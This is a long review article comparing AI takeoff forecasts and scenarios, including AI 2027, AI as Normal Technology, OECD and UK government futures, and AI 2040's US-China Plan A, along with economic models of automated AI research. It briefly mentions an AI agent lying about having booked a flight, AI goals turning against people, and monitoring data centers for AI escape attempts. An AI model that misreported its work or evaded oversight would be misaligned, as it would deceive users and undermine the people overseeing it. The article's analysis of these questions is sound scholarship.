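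This reply answers the argument from diffusion but not the argument about learning, because a company that adopts its own AI instantly may still be unable to teach it things that can only be learned from the outside world. The AI 2027 team responds with the example of driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some can manage after 10 or 20 hours, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed can't be a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn to drive. Those decades show that present AI needs far more data than a person does, and the team expects data efficiency to improve along with everything else.

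The example shows that the limit isn't fixed, but teenagers have spent more than 15 years learning how objects and people move before they start driving. The example also covers only learning. Society accepts new drivers after a short test because it has long experience of how people drive after passing. No such record exists for a new kind of AI, so somebody would still have to collect one.

The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI as a tool, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much there. Much of the error in election forecasts comes from chance, and they think trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human teams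 at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason for it to lie near human performance. An observer in 1980 might have placed the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and Metaculus then found better ways of combining many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a fixed biological limit. Better data and tools improve human forecasting, and AI may supply some of them. This reply answers the historical objection but makes the prediction harder to test, because it is unclear how much AI help the human team may have.

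The AI 2027 team also complains that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared the difficulty of foreseeing what comes after their scenario to that of predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The team thought this might mean a gap of 50 to 100 years, but admitted it was guessing.

### Where the two sides agree

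In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues write that some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop that July and were surprised to find none.

The two groups' agreement depends on a definition of "strong AGI", which they describe as something like humans in the cloud. Such an AI can learn, adapt to new situations, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and it can do nearly everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that people whose tasks are automated will probably be able to move to other tasks. They also expect that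 automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. Industries will hand over tasks slowly, as AI becomes reliable enough and they build new workflows around it.

Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. Both groups consider it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. High scores alone can't show which group is right, because both expect them. The groups disagree about how closely scores track usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI that beats people at a coding benchmark still may not be able to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for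 at least 50 years. Lifland and colleagues accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They regard some tests of AI research skills, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

Neither the AI 2027 authors nor Narayanan and Kapoor would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. An AI may do well on average and still fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting lost on the site and then lying about having made the booking. The AI 2027 authors think developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

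Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 would look basically the same as in 2025. The AI 2027 group barely agreed. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario.

### The laboratory or the world

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. By definition, it would adapt at least as well as the best people, so it would be better at the new tasks that people move to. Their argument that people will always find other work would then no longer hold.

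AI as Normal Technology disputes that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models. It argues that whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as on the system itself, and that building one would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. AI 2027 expects fully automated AI research to produce strong AGI without waiting for AI to spread through the economy.

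*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the Knight Institute essay, describes the essay's argument as a cycle in which each advance in AI has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI takes one year to develop and four years to spread widely enough to provide the experience the next generation needs. Making research ten times faster then shortens the cycle from five years to 4.1. If developers can get all that experience in the laboratory, the same speedup shortens the cycle from one year to about five weeks.

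The answer may vary by skill because, as in Laine's story, AI can practice programming and mathematics in a laboratory far more easily than running a company or treating patients. A fast takeoff would require skill at AI research to carry over to such work. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the suggestion that an AI with superhuman coding ability might acquire general skills, such as planning and managing a project, that would let it learn other work without much feedback. AI 2027 relies on a similar transfer for its last step to superintelligence.

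Neither side has direct evidence on this, because nobody has built an AI that far exceeds human researchers and then tried it on unfamiliar work. Self-driving cars support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but those systems generalized poorly from what they learned. A useful test would measure how much real-world experience each new generation of AI needs to become reliable at a job absent from its training. If that amount falls quickly, the case for slow feedback weakens.

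### Whether any pace could count as normal

If electricity was a normal technology, a technology can transform the whole economy and still be normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives being able to hand most of the big decisions in running a company to AI. The poster asks why anyone would call that normal. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, praised the label as a catchphrase but predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

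Narayanan and Kapoor have made this objection easier to raise. In their guide, they call the thesis "almost tautological" for many readers, since its core is that AI affects society through a long chain of causes and does its good or harm when people deploy it. They say that people who came around to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them were mistaken to do so, because the thesis doesn't predict that AI will stop improving. For the same reason, they say, a sudden breakthrough shouldn't count against it. They also describe the thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction and allow that human choices could lead to very different futures, including the one in AI 2027, so a fast takeoff could look like a failure to follow their advice.

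The broad framework is hard to refute for these reasons, but the predictions about speed are not. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade of the joint statement, or by about 2035, would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They expect economic effects over decades, with yearly growth like that which came with earlier technologies. A doubling of world output in four years, which Christiano would call a slow takeoff, would be much faster than they expect. Most of these tests will take years. Until then, AI that improves quickly but spreads slowly would fit both their view and the early part of AI 2027.

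Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to have a major effect in some field. They think that level of capability is necessary for such an effect but not always sufficient. If agents reached it and little changed, this would support the claim that the main barriers lie outside the technology.

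### What they have said in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they renamed after the essay. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of AI's slow effects on jobs, since growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he thought that risks such as hacking and biological weapons made AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They replied that AI's effects on jobs and its security risks are separate questions. Slow diffusion limits the effects on jobs, but an attacker can do harm without first reorganizing a company.

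Dangerous uses of AI may spread much faster than profitable ones, even if the economy changes slowly. To counter misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, which means strengthening society's defenses, for example by helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restricting AI models would delay misuse by a few months at most, because publicly available models were only months behind the best ones. They also admit that the US government has done little so far to build such defenses.

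A day later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released it, the code or the logs. Google also hadn't checked whether the agents had copied existing code, although simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Such long autonomous work weakens the claim that unreliability will keep agents from doing useful work. But agents can build and test an operating system entirely on a computer, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that requires feedback from the outside world.

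## How scenario writers choose a speed

The takeoffs described so far last from nine months to several decades. The lengths differ partly because the writers disagree about AI and partly because they set out to write different kinds of documents. A story with specific dates has to follow one pace, even if its writer thinks many are possible.

### One story near the most likely year

The AI 2027 team tried to make its story as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Lifland told AXRP that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives readers specific claims to dispute. On the largest questions, such as whether AI turns against people and how governments get involved, the team tried to show what it thought most likely. It then filled in details that it considered individually unlikely. For example, Lifland recalled giving the AI's goals in the story perhaps a 10%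 or 20% chance of being right. The team had to choose some goals for the plot to work, even though nobody can predict an AI's goals with confidence.

When the team began writing in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. His median had moved later by the time the story came out, but everyone on the team still regarded 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. The most likely year, or mode, can come well before the median if a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of superintelligence:

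| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 22% | 85% |
| After 2040 or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with these estimates could honestly write a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2027 while believing there is a 70% chance it will arrive later or never.

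A writer who gives each step of a takeoff its most likely length can end up with a takeoff much shorter than the median. Suppose a takeoff has two steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 24. The writer would give each step 3 months, for a total of 6. But the chance that both steps are short is only 36%. There is a 48% chance that one is short and the other long, for a total of 27 months, and a 16% chance that both are long, for a total of 48. The median takeoff therefore lasts 27 months, more than four times the scenario's 6 months. The difference shrinks if the two steps tend to be slow or fast together.

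Always choosing the most likely event would make a story too calm. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, although critics would have attacked each one as far-fetched.

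The team also settled the story's pace before it had finished calculating how long takeoff would take. It finished most of the work on computing power early and could easily adjust those numbers in the text. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. The takeoff forecast did affect how far apart the milestones are, but Lifland said the supplements mainly explain the team's reasoning. The story's nine months and the forecast's median of 13 months are close partly because the same people had a similar pace in mind throughout, so the agreement adds little support to either number.

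### Sets of futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and narrowed them to the nine yes-or-no conditions mentioned earlier, choosing ones that were as independent of each other as possible. CFG dropped sudden takeoff from the longer list because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of misaligned AI. It kept speed among the nine through a different condition, whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.

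*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. In the Plateau scenario, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. Early in 2027 the leading company gambles on one last training run with five times as much compute as any public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI stocks crash. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers get around its safeguards. Both endings follow from the same events, so readers can't tell from either one how fast CFG expects AI to progress.

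Some of CFG's choices connect speed to politics. The team ruled out scenarios in which the United States and China enter an arms race without automated AI research, because it assumed that governments wouldn't make AI a top security priority unless progress was very rapid. The set therefore doesn't help policymakers prepare for a race in which AI improves slowly.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) varies the speed of progress more directly. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four trajectories and assign no probabilities to them:

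| Trajectory | What AI can do in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with errors and a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people about a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals without supervision |

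Hobbs and colleagues make the last two trajectories concrete by extrapolating the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The horizon keeps doubling at its current rate if progress continues, while each doubling takes 10% less time than the last if progress accelerates. AI 2027's timelines forecast uses the same 10% rule for its fast curve. For software engineering, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Five years at that rate bring about eight and a half doublings, or a 380-fold increase, compared with about 18 doublings, or a 260,000-fold increase, under the 10% rule. A few years of data can hardly distinguish the two curves, which is a good reason to publish both.

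The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to be between "slows" and "continues", but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. These answers are a better guide to what the experts believed than the four trajectories, which look equally likely as presented.

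The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on advanced AI and its risks, presents the same four trajectories and treats all of them as plausible. Its writers worked with the OECD team on the scenarios, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

The OECD analysis uses information up to October 2025, and its slowest trajectory has already begun to look dated. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. That is near the upper end of what AI can do in 2030 under the OECD's slowest trajectory, in which progress stalls, although the measurement covers only software work.

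The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, wrote five scenarios. In two of them progress slows, in two it continues, and in the fifth, called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The office did not estimate how likely each one is. For the first version, in 2023, it narrowed 32 combinations of conditions to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. It used the same method for the update. The scenarios assume no new action by the British government, so that officials can test their policies against each one. A very fast scenario is useful for that purpose even if few of the experts expect it.

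### Essays without a dated story

An essay can argue for a speed without describing events month by month. Aschenbrenner dates his main milestones, but his argument for a one-year takeoff would still hold if AGI arrived a few years late. Narayanan and Kapoor commit to even fewer dates. Such an essay contains fewer details that later events could prove wrong than a month-by-month scenario does, but its author never has to show that the events could plausibly follow one another.

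Lifland said the AI 2027 team chose to write a story because people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen. The team spent a while trying to write a good ending in which the world has more than two or three months to make AI safe, but every version required governments to cooperate in ways the team found unrealistic.

### Speed as a choice

In the slowdown ending the team finally wrote, OpenBrain's committee votes to hold back for a few months. Events then resemble those in the race ending, including a deal between the United States and China, except that the American AI does what people want. The team thought the race ending more likely, but included the slowdown ending to show what success might require and to avoid seeming too certain of disaster.

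The length of this slowdown therefore reflects what the team thought was politically realistic, not an estimate of how long it would take to make AI safe. According to Lifland, all the authors would agree that the people in this ending couldn't be confident that things would go well. They succeed in the story, but that is weak evidence that a few months would be enough in reality.

The AI Futures Project chose the speed more freely in its next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The authors call this proposal Plan A and say they are recommending it, not predicting it. They put the chance that something like it will happen at only 5% to 20%. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* that they want development to take "maybe a decade or so,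 as opposed to just a single year".

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the deal works. The authors assume that the American government makes only good choices, while China and everyone else act in their own interests. The deal therefore has to work even if each side tries to cheat. China has a reason to accept because it is behind and the deal would guarantee a tie.

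First, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centers. This would find an estimated 98.5% of the chips. All of these go to licensed data centers, where each country's inspectors can use monitoring equipment to check what the other is doing. That equipment would take another year or two to develop.

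Both governments then set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They use billions of copies of this AI to work on making more advanced AI safe, while guards and other AIs watch for attempts to escape from the data centers. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs share human aims, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and other governments still make everyday policy.

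The authors decided against a longer delay because the deal might not last. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lapsed after a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. China might also hide the missing 1.5% of chips and use them to build a dangerous AI, though the authors estimate this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI might eventually need so few chips that nobody could find them.

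A delay also gives the world time to build more chips, which would make a later race faster if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo gave the same reason for doubting that a late takeoff would be slow. Plan A addresses this risk by ensuring that each country can destroy chips made after the deal, for instance by placing new data centers in third countries.

Plan A slows the growth of AI's abilities, but world output still rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year, according to a footnote in the scenario. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a dividend tied to the growth of computing power. Astral Codex Ten says the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Weaker AI therefore transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives. Christiano expected this order of events without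 any treaty, but in Plan A it results from an agreement.

The main criticism of the scenario is that it mixes forecast with recommendation. Readers can't easily tell which parts the authors want and which they included because nothing better seemed realistic. The date in the title is the clearest example. Alexander writes that the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should wait. Someone who knows only the title will probably think the authors want superintelligence in 2040. Omitting the dates after the deal would have made it clearer that the pace should depend on progress in safety research.

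Other critics question whether the deal could hold back AI even if both governments kept to it. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project published the plan, one reader argued that controlling large data centers isn't enough, because researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on ordinary computers. Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research, which could help researchers find such an algorithm. Another reader replied that the plan also includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. A contributor to the project preferred to leave algorithms alone and restrict the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The published plan also describes a longer pause, called Plan S, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might be better than Plan A.

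The plan also assumes that a very fast takeoff is close and that fear of losing to China drives it. If AI's effects spread slowly, governments will have less reason to accept such strict controls within a few years. They may also worry more about AI's effect on domestic politics than about each other. Treating a race as the natural starting point could make one more likely, as Kannegieter warned about Situational Awareness.

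### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. The US government, however, refused to slow AI development.

These pauses suggest that deliberate restraint, which Aschenbrenner left out of his list of bottlenecks, could limit the speed of takeoff. But they resemble AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which one company holds back, much more than Plan A, in which two governments stop everyone at once. A company that pauses alone falls further behind its rivals the longer it waits. A short pause also matters more in a fast takeoff. Three months would lengthen AI 2027's nine-month takeoff by a third, but a 30-year takeoff by less than 1%.

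Since Plan A, the AI Futures Project has paid more attention to what the United States could do by itself. In August 2026 it published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Because Chinese companies build heavily on American progress, he expects slowing the United States would slow China too. This approach wouldn't require a treaty first, but it would still require an American government willing to slow AI down.

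### The documents compared

The scenarios measure different things, so the times in this table are only roughly comparable. The OECD and British scenarios fix the end date at 2030 and vary how capable AI is by then.

| Document | Date | Form | Start and end milestones | Time between them | What sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 2023 | Economic model | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks; AI can do all of them | 3 years (median) | Size of the gap in effective compute, investment and automation |
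| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Forecast essay | Fully automated AI research; vastly superhuman AI | About 1 year | Tenfold faster algorithmic progress |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | April 2025 | Dated story | Superhuman coder; superintelligence | 9 months | AI's growing contribution to AI research |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | Dated story | Superhuman coder; superintelligence | A few months longer | The same, plus a company's decision to hold back |
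| *AI as Normal Technology* | April 2025 | Essay | New AI methods; transformed economy | Decades | Learning from real use and changing institutions |
| *A History of the Future* | 2025 | Dated story | Companies learn to run on AI labor; robots build an automated economy | Roughly a decade | Author's judgment of practical obstacles |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | Set of futures | None shared by all scenarios | Varies | Mainly whether automated research speeds up progress |
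| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | February 2026 | Set of futures | AI in late 2025; AI in 2030 | About 5 years (fixed) | Assumed rate of progress |
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Set of futures | AI in 2026; AI in 2030 | About 4 years (fixed) | Assumed rate of progress |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Recommendation told as a story | AI at the level of top human experts; superintelligence | About 5 years | A deal between the United States and China |

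## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

The fast takeoffs described so far depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Like Good's chain of machines, such a loop can speed up, keep a steady pace or slow down. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines when it speeds up. That depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much automated researchers can achieve without more chips for their experiments.

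### Returns to research

Economists often describe innovation with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

g = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which is an easy gain but can only be made once.

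The returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. While people do the research, keeping a steady pace requires more and more researchers. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software supplies the extra effort, because doubling the AI's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The doubled effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β × (1 − r)) times as long as the one before.

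If β is 1, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last when r is 1.5, and about 1.23 times as long when r is 0.7.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 | 15 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At an r of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take less than 21 months, so in practice the process would run until it reached a physical limit.

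The value of β affects how sharply progress speeds up. An r of 1.5 with a β of 1 requires a λ of 1.5. Doubling the number of researchers can at most double their combined output, so the example assumes that better software also makes each automated researcher better at the job. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last and the whole series takes about 29 months.

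An r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, since automation might make the first doubling very short. If automated researchers made progress 12 times as fast, the first doubling would take two weeks, and ten doublings would take about 15 months even at an r of 0.7. Aschenbrenner relied on such a one-time jump when he argued that progress could be very fast without continuing to accelerate.

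### The estimates and their data

To estimate r, researchers usually divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for several kinds of software and got values from 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based their central estimate of 1.2 on computer vision, where programs learn to recognize images. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, have estimates for both vision and language models. In a 2024 study of computer chess, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found a value below 1. Tadepalli sets these results beside his own:

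| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

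AI 2027's values of r are higher, at about 2.3 to 4. The AI Futures Project has since become more cautious. The median case of its December 2025 model corresponds to an r of about 0.8 when research taste is the only source of improvement.

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. With a β of 1, each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, and about a sixth as long at the top.

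The growth of software efficiency is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from 1.5 times a year for training small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research staff grows about 2.4 times a year, as Tadepalli assumes, these estimates give values of r from roughly 0.5 to more than 2.5. The same headcounts can therefore imply an accelerating or a slowing loop, depending on the measure of efficiency.

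The headcounts are also flawed because they often include sales and operations staff and don't show whether a company's later recruits are as good as its earlier ones. More seriously, some of the progress behind these values of r may have come from experiments on additional chips, which is also a weakness of Aschenbrenner's rough calculation. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions in the debate are shakier than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

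Even if r is well above 1, the size of an explosion depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated this by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become, then having others review the answers. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed it was fair to criticize the simulations for not allowing a much wider range, which would make very large explosions more likely.

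### More researchers or better ones

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, as if enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

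If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks left to people limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labor can raise output at most about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. If those chips supply ten times as much labor as the human staff, total research effort can't exceed 11 times its original level, however many tasks the AI learns.

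Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns for efficiency and capability are both above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07, based mainly on how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still done by people. These figures give a return of 3.45, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

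Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span published evidence that is noisy and describes the past. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

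METR's tasks are not a representative sample of AI research, so the figure of 60% is doubtful. If AI research includes more very long projects than METR's tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon will automate less of the work. But at the bottom of Tadepalli's range, where each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, the capability return is still about 1.4 if the other inputs keep their central values. A greater concern is that he counts only the chips that run automated researchers, not those needed for experiments and for training new models. If those chips are scarce, an explosion is less likely than his simulations suggest.

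### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

How much the supply of chips limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose research output depends equally on labor and computing power. Automation multiplies the labor while the computing power stays the same. Economists commonly use this formula:

output = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

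At an elasticity of exactly 1, output is the square root of labor times compute. If both inputs start at 1, the results are:

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with a million times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | Unlimited |

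The row for 0.83 matches an example in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Davidson presents this as the economists' case against an explosion. A ceiling of 30 would allow Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup and the multiplier of 25 that AI 2027 gives its first superhuman researchers. It would rule out AI 2027's later multipliers of 250 and 2,000, unless better research taste can raise the ceiling.

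*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a self-sustaining explosion on fixed hardware at different values of the elasticity. If it is above 1, labor can increasingly replace computing power, and an explosion requires the usual condition that r exceeds 1. If it is exactly 1, extra labor counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

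One study estimated how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used more computing power per employee. The stronger this response, the higher the elasticity of substitution. In this version of the estimate, the elasticity is 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

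The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu measure the supply of such experiments by dividing a company's computing power for research by the amount it uses to train its models. If both grow a hundredfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Computing power became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

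The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. There are only 27 yearly observations from four companies, many of the salaries are estimates from job postings and similar sources, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing over time. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the true ratio changed, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means in effect that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

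History offers some evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between researchers and raw computing power. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit on progress. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because the computing power needed for each one has grown along with the supply of chips.

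### Algorithms that need scale

A software intelligence explosion also requires better algorithms to keep improving AI while computing power stays fixed. According to an influential 2024 estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by removing them from small models and measuring how much more computing power the models then needed.

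Together, the tested inventions made the small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better training data, still left the total below 100.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in algorithms that help more as models get larger. One was the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If this trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to the early Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds another factor of 3.7. Together, these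 two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers can account for.

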